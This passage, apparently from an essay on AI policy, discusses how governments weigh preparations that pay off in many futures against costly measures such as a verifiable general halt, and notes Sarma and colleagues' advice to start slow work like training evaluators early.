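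Governments that prefer measures useful in many futures could neglect an expensive measure that is badly needed in one of them. A general halt, for example, would be wasteful in most futures but might be essential in a few. The principle is a good guide to what to do first, but governments still need a plan for responding to evidence of much greater risk.

Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. They advise starting at once and giving priority to what people can do quickly. A government could require incident reports within months, but it would probably need years to train enough evaluators or negotiate a halt that other countries could verify. It therefore can't wait for decisive evidence before starting the slower work.
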